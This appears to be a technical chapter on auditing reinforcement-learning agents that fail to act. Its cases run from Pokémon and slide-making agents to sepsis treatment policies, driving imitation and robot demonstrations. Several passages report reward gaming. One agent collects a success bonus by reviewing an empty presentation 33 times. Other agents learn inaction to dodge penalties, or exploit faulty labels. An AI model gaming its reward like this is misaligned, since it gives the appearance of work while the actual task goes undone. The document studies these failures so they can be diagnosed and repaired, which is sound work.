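In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents to play the opening of the game Pokémon Red. The agents had nine actions: the four directions, A, B, Start, Select and doing nothing. Early versions ended up repeatedly pressing A or doing nothing, so the researchers added penalties for pressing the same button or staying in the same place several times in a row. They also removed Start and Select, and logged the action counts every 5,000 steps.

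| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 27.2% | 68.2% |
| No-op | 28.4% | 7.5% |
| A | 32.1% | 24.3% (with B) |
| Other buttons | 12.3% (by subtraction) | – |
| Reported entropy | 1.21 bits | 1.82 bits |

The agent used to do nothing more often than it moved, but afterwards it moved about nine times as often as it did nothing.

The reported entropy of 1.21 bits can't be right for the shares in the first column. Entropy is lowest when each group contains only one action, for example if every movement was "up" and every other button press was B. Even then it would be

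$$0.526 + 0.516 + 0.511 + 0.372 = 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

where the terms are for A, no-op, movement and the other buttons. If the agent used all four directions equally and the other three buttons equally, the entropy would be 2.66 bits. Using natural logarithms by mistake doesn't explain the discrepancy either, since the minimum would still be 1.33. One possible explanation is that Mudireddy and Patibandla averaged the entropies of separate stretches of play, which gives a lower number than pooling the actions first, but they don't say so.

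The second figure, 1.82 bits, is possible, since the shares after the change allow anything from 1.15 to 2.76 bits. But if it is correct, the entropy fell, because it was at least 1.92 bits before. Mudireddy and Patibandla report a rise of about 50% and treat it as a gain in exploration. The agent's behaviour may well have improved, but the published shares don't support that rise.

Removing two buttons also changes how often an agent would move or do nothing by chance. With nine actions, a random agent moves 44% of the time and does nothing 11%. With seven, it moves 57% of the time and does nothing 14%. The trained agent therefore went from well below the random rate of movement to somewhat above it. This change is real, but it is smaller relative to chance than in raw percentages.

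The new reward also encourages a more varied histogram directly. It penalises repetition and adds a small bonus whenever the last several actions include at least four different ones. An agent could collect the bonus by pressing varied buttons to no purpose. The histogram shows that the agent responded to the new reward, but task results are needed to show whether it plays better. Mudireddy and Patibandla report success in roughly 65% of episodes for leaving the house, 60% for reaching tall grass and 50% for winning the first battle, but they give no corresponding results for the agent without the penalties.

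### Actions that do nothing under another name

PokeRL also shows that counting actions by name can give misleading results. In Pokémon Red, the first press of a direction turns the character and only the second moves it. When the software treated one press as a step, the agent spun on the spot, and a histogram of its actions would have counted every turn as movement. Logging the character's position before and after each action would have revealed the problem, which Mudireddy and Patibandla fixed by making each movement action press the button twice.

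The slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* is a clearer case of effective no-ops. None of its 14 tools was a "wait" command, so its explicit no-op share was always zero. But it reviewed an empty presentation 35 times. A histogram grouped by purpose would show these reviews as 100% "quality control", while a column recording whether each action changed the presentation would show "no" 35 times.

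The agent could have learned from the first review that the presentation was empty, so by the strict definition perhaps 34 of the 35 calls were effective no-ops. But software that compares whole observations might find none unless it ignores the number of turns remaining, which changes after every call.

Logging each reward term separately would have revealed the same problem. The environment's step reward is the change in the presentation's quality, plus 0.01 if the action succeeds or minus 0.02 if it fails. The agent's total of 0.35 came entirely from the success bonus, while the quality term stayed at zero. *Learning to Present* describes this reward as potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee doesn't cover a fixed bonus for any successful action, just as it doesn't cover a fixed penalty for acting.

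Regular counts would also have shown when the collapse happened. The version saved at step 200 completed 95.8% of the test presentations. By step 300, the agent took two productive actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns, so reviews made up 94% of its actions. The rewards still varied considerably at that point, and the researchers at first took this as a sign of healthy variety in the agent's behaviour. Testing showed that the variation was left over from the original model. A histogram of tool calls from each saved version would have tested their interpretation directly.

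### Logging the policy without exploration noise

Many training methods make the agent take some random actions to explore. In ε-greedy, a common method, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. The training log records these random actions alongside the ones the policy chose. Suppose a pump agent has learned always to wait, ε is 0.1, and half of its random actions are repair attempts. The log will then record a repair attempt on about 5% of steps, and at least one in about 23% of five-step episodes, even though the policy never chooses to repair.

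Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, found a more damaging version of this problem. In Keys World, a small grid of rooms, his agents had 500 steps to collect keys, open two doors and reach a goal. He trained ten agents for a million steps each with ε at 0.1. The environment also gave every move a 10% chance of a random outcome.

Most of the agents learned to push against a wall in one or more squares of the hallway, and so stayed put. During training, a random move eventually freed them to carry on towards the goal, so the fault didn't show in the learning curves. When Nodari tested the agents without their own random actions, they succeeded only about 30% of the time on average. The environment's random outcomes presumably still applied, in which case a stuck agent had to wait about 10 steps for a random move instead of about 5. Some of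 those moves would not have freed it, and it could easily return to the same square.

A histogram of requested actions would count every push as movement, even in the test. The auditor would need to find the steps on which the agent asked to move but stayed in place, then group them by square. Results also differed greatly between seeds. One of the ten agents had learned an optimal policy. If it succeeded every time, the other nine succeeded about 22% of the time on average. Nodari used only the optimal agent for the rest of his experiments. Another ten agents, trained with additional reward shaping, all learned the task.

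Exploration noise is different from randomness in the policy itself. Suppose a pump policy gives a repair attempt a probability of 30% at every step. If the agent samples from these probabilities, it makes at least one attempt in 83% of five-step episodes on pumps that it fails to repair. If it always takes the most likely action during testing, it never attempts a repair. Rice and colleagues found that this choice can greatly change a result. KEEP scored −187.32 when it sampled its actions, as it does in its published evaluation, and −552.22 when it always took the most likely one.

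The final counts should therefore come from the policy as it will run in deployment, with any added exploration switched off. If the policy samples its actions, the auditor should repeat the test with several random seeds for both the sampling and the environment. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios, changing only the sampling seed, and the average scores differed by as much as 14.9 points. With little extra effort, the auditor can also count the policy's most likely action at each step. A large difference between this histogram and the histogram of sampled actions means that the agent depends on chance to keep acting.

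## Judging whether the agent acts when it should

An accurate histogram shows how often an agent acts, but an agent can act at the right rate and still choose the wrong cases. Suppose a test has 1,000 pumps, 100 of which have a jammed valve. Assume that every attempt to repair a jammed valve succeeds. A *false action* is an attempt to repair a healthy pump.

| Agent | Share of waits | Score | Action recall | False actions |
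|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| Acts at random in 10% of cases | 90% | 82% | 10% | 90 |
| Competent | 89% | 95% | 80% | 30 |
| Attempts repairs on 110 healthy pumps | 89% | 79% | 0% | 110 |
| Always attempts a repair | 0% | 10% | 100% | 900 |

The competent agent repairs 80 of the jammed valves, waits on the other 20 and makes 30 needless attempts. It waits almost exactly as often as the random agent but repairs eight times as many valves. The agent in the fourth row has the same histogram as the competent agent but repairs no valves.

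Action recall isn't enough alone either, because an agent that always attempts a repair has a recall of 100%. The auditor should report it beside the false-action rate, which is the share of no-action cases in which the agent acts. The false-action rate is 3.3% for the competent agent and 10% for the random one. The random agent's recall is also 10%, because its actions don't depend on the gauge. Subtracting the false-action rate from recall gives 0 for the null agent, the random agent and the agent that always acts, and 77 percentage points for the competent agent. Medical researchers call this difference Youden's index and use it to judge diagnostic tests.

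### Labelling the cases and tabulating the actions

The auditor should label each case by whether the agent should act, before looking at what the agent did. Sometimes a rule is enough, such as the potassium threshold in MedAgentBench. In other tasks, the label can come from a reference solution or an expert. A third label for cases where the right choice is unclear helps keep them from distorting the two rates.

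If a task takes several steps, the label usually applies to the whole episode. The pump agent has five steps to repair a jammed valve, so waiting on the first step isn't yet a mistake.

For the action-required cases, the table needs separate counts of correct actions, wrong actions and no action, with effective no-ops counted as no action. An agent that always waits and one that always attempts the wrong repair both have a recall of 0, but only the first has a no-op policy.

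False actions and completed actions need separate columns, as *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) shows. The benchmark tested sixteen systems on 555 simulated business tasks, such as processing a customer's order. Some tasks include checks that the agent did nothing forbidden, such as changing other customers' records. On these tasks, the systems passed the forbidden-action checks in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. An agent that called no tools would pass those checks every time. In the 24.4% of trials that make up the difference, a system did nothing forbidden and still failed, though some of these failures were presumably wrong or incomplete actions rather than inaction.

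Banerjee and colleagues sensibly count a required action only if it runs successfully, but count a forbidden action even if the tool rejects it. Recall is therefore calculated from executed actions, while false actions are counted from requested ones.

#### Labels from trying every action

In a simulator, the auditor can label a case by trying each option. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a controller that directs a language-model agent. At each decision point, the controller can tell the agent to ask the user a question, look something up, make a change it can undo, or make one it can't. The researchers copied the environment at 1,036 such points, forced each allowed action for one turn, let the agent finish by itself, and scored the result for success, cost and serious errors.

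These labels showed where the controller's choices fell short of the best ones. Points where a lookup was best accounted for 48.7% of the shortfall, and the controller made a reversible change at all 53 of them. Another 44.8% came from points where asking was best, but the controller asked on only 0.36% of decisions.

Bringing the controller's action histogram closer to the ideal one does not guarantee better decisions. Liu and colleagues tried two adjustments that made the rare actions more frequent, raising the share of questions from 0.2% to 10.8%. Both slightly reduced the controller's score, by 0.0014 and 0.0066, presumably because many of the extra actions came at the wrong points.

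Labels made this way also need checking. When the researchers repeated the process three times with different random seeds, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 points the runs shared. An auditor should try each option several times and mark a case as unclear if the best action keeps changing.

### How many action-required cases are enough

An agent that takes no correct action in 100 action-required cases might still have a small chance of acting correctly. If its true recall is r, it will take no correct action in n independent cases with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on recall, with 95% confidence:

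$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 cases the bound is about 3%. For a test with only 20 jammed valves it is 14%, so an agent that repaired none of the 20 might still repair one in seven over many more cases. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 cases.

The rates in the first table also have margins of error. The competent agent's recall of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%, while its false-action rate of 3.3% has an interval of 2.3% to 4.7%. The recall is much less certain because it comes from 100 cases, while the false-action rate comes from 900. If action-required cases are rare, the auditor should include more of them than the agent would meet in use. This doesn't bias recall or the false-action rate, as long as the added cases are typical of their kind.

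It does change the overall score, which the auditor must recalculate for the real mix. If a share u of cases need no action, and the agent has recall r and false-action rate f, the score is

$$u(1-f) + (1-u)r$$

If only 1% of pumps had jammed valves, the competent agent would score 96.5% and the null agent 99%. The null agent has the higher score whenever fewer than 4% of pumps need a repair. But at 1%, the competent agent makes 8 useful repairs and 33 needless attempts per 1,000 pumps, so it is still worth using if one useful repair does more good than about four needless attempts do harm.

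These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but benchmarks often contain many variants of the same task. Liu and colleagues compared their controller with simpler rules by repeatedly dividing the same 82 task families into training and test sets. When they calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole families, the intervals were between six and seven and a half times as wide, and all three included zero. If 100 action-required cases were ten copies each of ten tasks, and an agent behaved the same way on every copy, an agent with no correct actions would have an upper bound of 26% instead of 3%.

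### Replacing the agent's actions with no-ops

The *substitution test* measures what an agent's actions achieve. The auditor runs the agent on a set of cases, then repeats the cases with the same starting states and random seeds but replaces the agent's actions with no-ops. The difference in results is what the actions contributed.

In the test of 1,000 pumps, replacing the competent agent's actions with waits lowers its score from 95% to 90%. The loss looks small because 30 avoided mistakes partly offset 80 lost repairs, so these results also need splitting by type of case. The same replacement would raise the random agent's score from 82% to 90%, since most of its attempts were needless.

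The auditor may already have the result of replacing every action, since that turns the agent into a null agent. Replacing only some actions gives more detail. For example, the auditor could replace one kind of action throughout the test, or every action taken in one type of state.

Replacing a single action can be misleading, because the agent may take it at the next step. For a pump agent with a 60% success rate, replacing the first attempt on a jammed valve with a wait reduces the expected return of 0.86 by only 0.013, while replacing all five attempts reduces it to 0. The labels in *Agents' Last Doubt* have the same problem, since the forced action lasts one turn and the agent can recover afterwards.

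#### Separating timing from quantity

An agent's actions might help only because it acts often enough. To test whether the timing matters, the auditor needs another control that acts equally often but at random moments.

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control in *Ask Your Advisor*. They trained a controller called ARIA to decide when a cheap language model should consult a more expensive one. At each opportunity, ARIA either requests advice or stays silent, and silence leaves the cheap model's work unchanged. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

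| Benchmark | Never consults | Consults at random | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 18.0% | 28.0% | 48.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 21.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| τ²-bench (telecoms support) | 72.5% | 85.8% | 93.3% |

On SWE-bench, replacing all of ARIA's consultations with silence would lower the score by 30 points. Random consultations recover 10 of those points, so most of the benefit seems to come from timing. On Terminal-Bench, random consultations recover 9.4 of the 13.4 points gained by ARIA's consultations. The remaining 4 could easily be chance, since both methods' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. The comparison on τ²-bench is less exact because the random control consulted 12% less often than ARIA.

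The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* originally overrode the underlying agent's choice at 93% of decision points, which lowered the benchmark score by 0.071. It would have failed a substitution test, since replacing its actions with no-ops would have improved the score. Liu and colleagues then made the controller hand back control for the rest of the task once it had chosen the same action three times in a row. After this change, it overrode 23% of decisions and raised the score by 0.034.

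They also tested a schedule that intervened about as often but always took the same action. The controller beat it by 0.020, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.044, and a repeat was also inconclusive. The improvement may therefore come mostly from intervening less, and the researchers don't claim that the controller's particular choices explain it.

An action can also be well timed but have no effect. On SWE-bench, 58% of ARIA's failures happened mainly because the cheap model ignored the advice it received. A count of consultations would include all of this advice, even though the result might have been the same without it.

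### Power grids, where waiting is usually right

An agent that controls a power grid can change how electricity flows, for example by switching connections at a substation, but it usually has no reason to act while every line is within its limits. So a good agent and a no-op policy will both wait most of the time, and their overall action histograms may look almost the same.

A simulator makes this easier to audit, because the auditor can label every scenario by running it with a null agent, which does nothing. If the grid stays up, the scenario didn't require action. If the grid fails, the scenario either required action or was impossible to save, and a search with much more computing time than the agent has may show which. Action recall is the share of scenarios requiring action in which the agent keeps the grid running. The auditor should also check the scenarios that didn't require action,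 since an agent can cause a failure by switching something unnecessarily.

Labelling whole scenarios is better than labelling individual steps, because the best moment to act may have passed by the time a line is overloaded. A count of only the overloaded steps would then miss the agent's earlier failure to act.

### Sepsis, where nobody knows the right rate

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best dose for a given patient is often uncertain. Researchers can't test a never-treat policy on patients the way they could test a no-op policy in a power-grid simulator. Instead, they train and evaluate policies on past hospital records, which contain only the outcomes of the treatments doctors chose.

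*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of vasopressors, with the lowest level of each being no treatment. The only reward came at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

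The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm learned that aggressive treatment led to poor results. It had almost no records of very sick patients who went untreated, so it had little evidence that withholding treatment would be worse.

The underlying problem is a preference for options that are rare in the records, of which inaction is only one. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes an earlier criticism that such methods may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients, because rare actions can have high but unreliable value estimates.

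#### Mixing mild and severe cases

Another cause of inaction is a state that contains very different patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found that such mixed states bias the learned policies towards inaction. This could happen if, for example, a treatment helped everyone but doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
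|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Both together | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

Treated patients died more often than untreated ones (33% versus 20%), so an algorithm that can't distinguish severe from mild cases will learn not to treat, although treatment lowers the death rate in severe and mild cases alike. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty* reduces the problem by grouping patients by the measurements most closely related to their treatment and outcome.

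#### Why past records can favour a policy that never treats

Evaluating a policy from records of other people's decisions is called *off-policy evaluation*. A common approach gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. In its basic form, the weight for one patient is

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π_e is the policy under evaluation, π_b is the doctors' policy, and the product runs over every decision during the patient's stay. If π_e never treats, the weight is zero for anyone who received either treatment at any point.

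Suppose the records come from a technician who repaired all 100 pumps with jammed valves and left the 900 healthy pumps alone. Only the records of the healthy pumps match a never-repair policy, so the policy appears to keep every pump working, when it would actually leave 100 broken. No weighting can correct this, because the records contain no jammed valve that the technician left alone.

Gottesman and colleagues found this effect in the sepsis data. Under one standard estimator, never treating anyone seemed to give better results than the doctors, the learned policy or random treatment. The patients who had received neither treatment were at lower risk to begin with.

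The estimate for the learned policy was also based on few patients. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched only 167 patients. An auditor should therefore report the number of matching patients beside any estimate of this kind.

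A simpler method checks whether patients die less often when the dose they received is close to the dose the policy recommends. This pattern does not show that the policy is good, because Gottesman and colleagues also found it for a random policy and for one that never treats. When the recommended dose is always zero, the gap equals the dose received. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the patients with large gaps are mostly the sicker ones. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) nevertheless uses this comparison to suggest that following its policy could improve survival.

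#### What an auditor can do without the right answer

One useful check is to run obviously bad policies through the same evaluation. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) uses policies that give no drugs, the maximum dose or a random dose as worst-case benchmarks. If the no-drug policy scores well, as it did for Gottesman and colleagues, the evaluation doesn't reliably detect excessive inaction.

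Auditors can also compare the policy with doctors, but an overall comparison has the same weakness as an overall histogram. In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies*, 10.7% of patients received vasopressors in the first two hours after sepsis began, and 14.1% would have received them under the learned policy. This suggests that learned policies don't always treat too little, but the two figures don't show whether the policy would treat the same patients. Agreement with doctors can be equally uninformative, because a policy that never gave vasopressors would match the doctors' decisions for 89% of patients in those two hours.

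*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares the policy with the doctors state by state. It measures how often they choose the same action, how likely the policy was to choose the doctor's action, and how far apart their action probabilities are. These measures show that a policy differs from the doctors but not whether it treats more or less. The auditor should also compare how often the policy and the doctors choose no treatment at each level of severity, which would make it easy to see if the policy withholds treatment from the sickest patients.

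Experts can label some of the cases. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) describes a pilot study with three intensive-care consultants. The study scores separately whether they would choose an action and whether they find it acceptable, since two doses can be equally acceptable even if most doctors prefer one. The acceptability score is more useful for an audit of inaction. A case requires action if none of the experts would accept withholding treatment, and should stay in the "unclear" group if they disagree. With only three experts, though, a second panel might well label many cases differently.

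The auditor can also identify which recommendations the records cannot test. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty* sorts the possible treatments for each state into accepted, rejected and unobserved. If a policy recommends no treatment in a state where doctors always treated, that recommendation counts as unobserved, however high its estimated value.

Newer methods are designed to stay closer to what doctors do. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices, then used a separate model to pick the most promising of several suggestions, which makes the policy less likely to recommend something doctors rarely do. The policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (interval 0.091 to 0.300), but this estimate also comes from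 past records. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee enough data on every treatment it selects. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) had made a similar point about earlier sepsis methods, which all relied on off-policy evaluation, so reliable benchmarks were still hard to find.

### When an accurate count leads to the wrong conclusion

Action counts can wrongly suggest that an agent has learned nothing about when to act. Liu and colleagues also trained controllers on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, and these controllers chose to hand the customer over to a human in all 6,771 test decisions.

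The cause was in the training labels. To save time, the researchers had stopped each trial run after a fixed number of turns, but τ²-bench gives a score of zero to any conversation that neither the agent nor the customer has ended. Handing over was the only action that ended the conversation by itself, so only it could score above zero. The controllers had learned what the labels rewarded, and the experiment didn't show whether they could have learned anything better.

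The controllers handed over every time, so the count was correct, but it couldn't show whether they had failed to learn or the labels were faulty. Averaging the labels for each action before training would have revealed the fault, because the average would have been exactly zero for every action except one. The 6,771 decisions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers reused 873 distinct decision points across many splits of the data.

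Similar counts can also make it look as if agents have settled on the same policy when they haven't. Sowietzki and colleagues trained three copies of ARIA on τ²-bench, each with a different random seed. The copies consulted at similar rates throughout training, but their choices in particular states kept changing.

ARIA describes each moment by the stage of the task, whether the last step produced an error, and whether it has already consulted. On τ²-bench, nine of these states come before the final stage and involve no error. The three finished copies agreed in only two of the nine. The disagreement would matter little if it occurred mostly in rare states, which an auditor can check by weighting each state by how often it occurs in the test.

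ARIA also stays silent for two different reasons. It may have learned that advice doesn't help enough to justify giving it, or it may be in a state it never encountered in training, where silence is the default. On τ²-bench, the states it never encountered were all ones in which an error had just occurred. If an error did occur in use, ARIA would stay silent without having learned whether advice would help. Recording how often the agent encountered each state in training would distinguish these default silences from the learned ones.

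## Finding the cause and repairing the reward

An audit can show that an agent fails to act when it should, but several faults can produce the same counts. An agent that maintains a pump but never repairs it may have learned to wait because failed attempts were penalised, because the scorer passes idle runs, or because it was trained on recordings of a technician who spent most of the day watching the gauge. It may also be requesting repairs that never reach the pump. A new reward would fix only some of these faults, so the designer should find the cause before changing anything.

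### Four causes and a test for each

The table lists the tests roughly in order of cost. The first two need no training.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Action interface | Send a correct sequence of actions through the agent's own interface | The sequence fails, or the log shows requests that never ran |
| Scorer | Run a null agent | The null agent passes many cases that the agent trained on |
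| Training data | Retrain without the idle steps in the demonstrations | The new policy acts |
| Reward | Retrain with the penalty at zero | The new policy acts |

A benchmark's reference solution often works for the interface test. The null-agent score explains the agent's behaviour only if the agent was trained on that scorer. If training used a separate reward, the score explains only why nobody noticed the inactivity.

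Retraining with the penalty at zero requires several seeds and no other changes. If the agent recovers, the penalty caused the inaction, either by making waiting the best policy or only by stopping the agent from practising enough to become competent. To find out which, the designer can continue training a competent policy with the original penalty. A competent pump agent gains reward on average from each attempt, so it should stay active. If an agent drifts back into waiting, its reward probably favours waiting.

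Testing several penalties shows more than testing zero alone. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that had to remove some patterns of living cells from a grid and were penalised for disturbing others. The exact penalty coefficient made little difference below about 0.35, but above that the agents gave up the task and soon caused almost no disturbance. No value gave both good performance and little disturbance, so tuning the penalty could not have repaired these agents.

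In a harder version, where the agents had to create patterns, every agent scored lower than one that did nothing. The score was 75 times the reward, plus up to 25 for finishing quickly, minus 200 times the measured side effects. An agent that earned the full reward of 1 and finished in 500 of the 1,000 steps would have 87.5 points before side effects were subtracted, so side effects above 0.44 would make its score negative.

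### Driving policies that stay stopped

Some idle policies were trained without a reward, so there is none to repair. In *behaviour cloning*, a policy learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated cars trained this way, with an automated driver as the expert. The cars stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the researchers call the *inertia problem*.

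This happens because a stopped car in the recordings is nearly always still stopped in the next frame. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording has 10 frames per second, a policy that never pulls away would match the expert in about 299 of the 300 frames. The policy can therefore learn not to accelerate because the car's speed is low, so once the car stops for any reason, it stays stopped.

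This is a case of *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that, because of this, an imitating policy can perform worse when given more information. However, hiding the speed isn't an easy solution, because the car needs it to judge when to brake or accelerate.

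More data of the same kind didn't help either. Codevilla and colleagues compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds. The share of such failures rose with the amount of data, presumably because the extra hours added a lot of waiting but little variety.

Training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, as well as choose its actions, reduced the problem. Predicting speed encourages the network to use visual cues such as traffic lights and clear road. Some cars still got stuck, but in an unfamiliar town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

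The random seed may be part of the cause, along with the data. Of two policies trained on the same recordings with different seeds, one crashed more, while the other often stopped when nothing was in its way and ran out of time. A histogram of their throttle settings showed the difference. A designer who retrains only once after changing the data could easily mistake the effect of a lucky seed for a repair.

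*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that speeding up a car to avoid inertia can cause collisions. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists another remedy, which is to disturb the car during data collection and record how it recovers. This gives the policy examples of leaving an unusual state, and such examples are rare in ordinary driving.

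### Removing idle frames from robot demonstrations

Robot demonstrations often begin with a pause before the operator moves. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the effect of removing these pauses on a task where a robot arm had to put a green ball in a basket. The pauses had a median length of 2.8 seconds and made up 17.4% of all frames. When Cowling trained the arm on the original recordings with a method called Diffusion Policy, it never started in 106 of 110 episodes. With the pauses removed, it failed to start in 15 of 150, and nine of those failures came from policies trained on only 12 demonstrations. Successes rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150.

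Cowling also checked the interface. In the episodes where the arm froze, the recorded commands stayed near the starting position, so the arm was following the policy's commands. To rule out a change in the equipment, he retrained a policy on the original recordings and tested it alongside the new policies. The retrained policy failed to start in 9 of 10 episodes.

The pauses don't always cause freezing, though. Two other methods, ACT and π0.5, learned from the same untrimmed recordings and started in all 610 of their episodes. Two more Diffusion Policy models started in most episodes despite the pauses. The data and the training method seem to cause the problem together, so a designer could change either.

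Results for a fourth method, SmolVLA, show how failures to start can distort a comparison by looking like a loss of skill. When the number of demonstrations rose from 50 to 100, successes fell from 21 to 14 out of 40 episodes, mostly because the arm started in only 23 episodes, down from 32. Among the episodes that started, the success rate changed little, from 66% to 61%.

#### Which pauses to remove

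*SCAP* (2026) treats a frame as idle only if every joint turns by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's width changes by less than 0.0001 metres. Without the gripper condition, the rule would delete the moment when a motionless arm grasps an object. After removing the idle frames, the researchers set each remaining frame's target to the next remaining frame, so the policy learns to move to the next position instead of waiting.

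Their rule also removes pauses in the middle of a task, which is riskier than trimming the start. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that experts often pause or make small movements where a task needs precision. Removing those frames could teach the robot to rush. The paper's method instead detects when the trained policy has barely moved for longer than a set time, and then disturbs it. *SCAP* warns that its checks don't justify removing waits during contact when the robot is in use. It therefore seems sensible to remove the initial pause first, and others only if the policy still freezes.

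### Penalties with and without an outcome reward

Even if the reward is at fault, the designer may still need a penalty, because some actions are harmful. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies how to keep such a penalty without making the agent passive. In one example, an agent phones a bank for a customer and shouldn't call outside business hours. An outcome reward can't teach the agent this rule if the forbidden call would still solve the customer's problem.

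Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds a second signal. A fixed rule checks every action, subtracts λ for a forbidden one and adds β for one that meets an obligation, such as reading a file before changing it. If O is the outcome and Φ is the signal from these rules, the variance of the reward within a GRPO group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

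When every run fails, O is the same for all of them, so only the middle term remains and the agent learns only from the rules. This can be useful, but it is also how the pump agent learns to wait, since the rewards for three failed attempts and one idle run differ only by the penalty.

Li and Shi tested a penalty alone on a 30-billion-parameter model that proved theorems step by step. The model lost reward for each step with an error and earned nothing for progress or a finished proof. Its success rate collapsed to about zero on all three seeds. The break-even formula predicts this result. With no reward for success, G is 0 and the threshold is 100%, so an agent that ever fails does best by not trying.

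Adding a credit for progress to the same penalty led to perfect success on one seed and collapse on the other two. Three signals without a penalty worked on every seed. None of these five conditions seems to have combined the penalty with a reward for finished proofs, so the experiment doesn't show whether that combination would have prevented the collapse.

Evidence for the combination comes from TerminalBench's command-line tasks, where the rules penalised destructive commands. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model over five seeds.

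| | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% ± 7.6 | 9.7% ± 6.0 |
| Violations per episode | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The penalty didn't make this agent passive. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to 0.05. But the additional actions didn't complete more tasks, and the success rate may have fallen, since the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the success rates themselves.

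#### Four rules for designing a penalty

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that software can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative. If the pump agent loses reward for opening a valve under pressure, for example, it should gain some for releasing the pressure first.
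4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the correct action early in training, if necessary by showing it demonstrations, and that it can't earn the credit without really doing what the rule requires.

They also recommend removing the extra signal once the agent reliably follows the rules.

An outcome reward isn't always enough to keep an agent acting. On airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, Li and Shi tried general rules such as confirming before making a change, apparently alongside the outcome reward. The agent soon stopped making the risky changes, since this was the easiest way to avoid breaking a rule. Rules based on the airline's own policies avoided the collapse, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. A penalty for breaking a rule therefore works best when following the rule also helps complete the task.

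The evidence has several limits. The TerminalBench agent rarely succeeded, so the test is weak evidence about capable agents. Li and Shi chose the rules by hand and used simulated tasks instead of live phone calls. Results in the theorem-proving experiment varied so much between seeds that Li and Shi report only which signals survived, not the size of the differences. Li works for Pine AI, which sells the kind of phone agent the paper describes. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction.

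### Whether to penalise inaction

Li and Shi advise never penalising omission, but the reward that Mantravadi and colleagues used for medical orders penalises finishing without using any tool. The reason for the advice doesn't apply to this penalty. An agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by doing nothing, but to avoid this one it has to use a tool. Software can also easily check whether it used one.

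An agent penalised for waiting may do something else pointless instead. Suppose the designer penalises the pump agent 0.3 for every wait. On a healthy pump, five waits now lose 1.5, while five needless repair attempts lose 1, so the agent scores better by trying to repair healthy pumps. If it can reread the gauge without penalty, it will do even better by rereading it five times, which replaces an explicit no-op with an action that is a no-op in effect.

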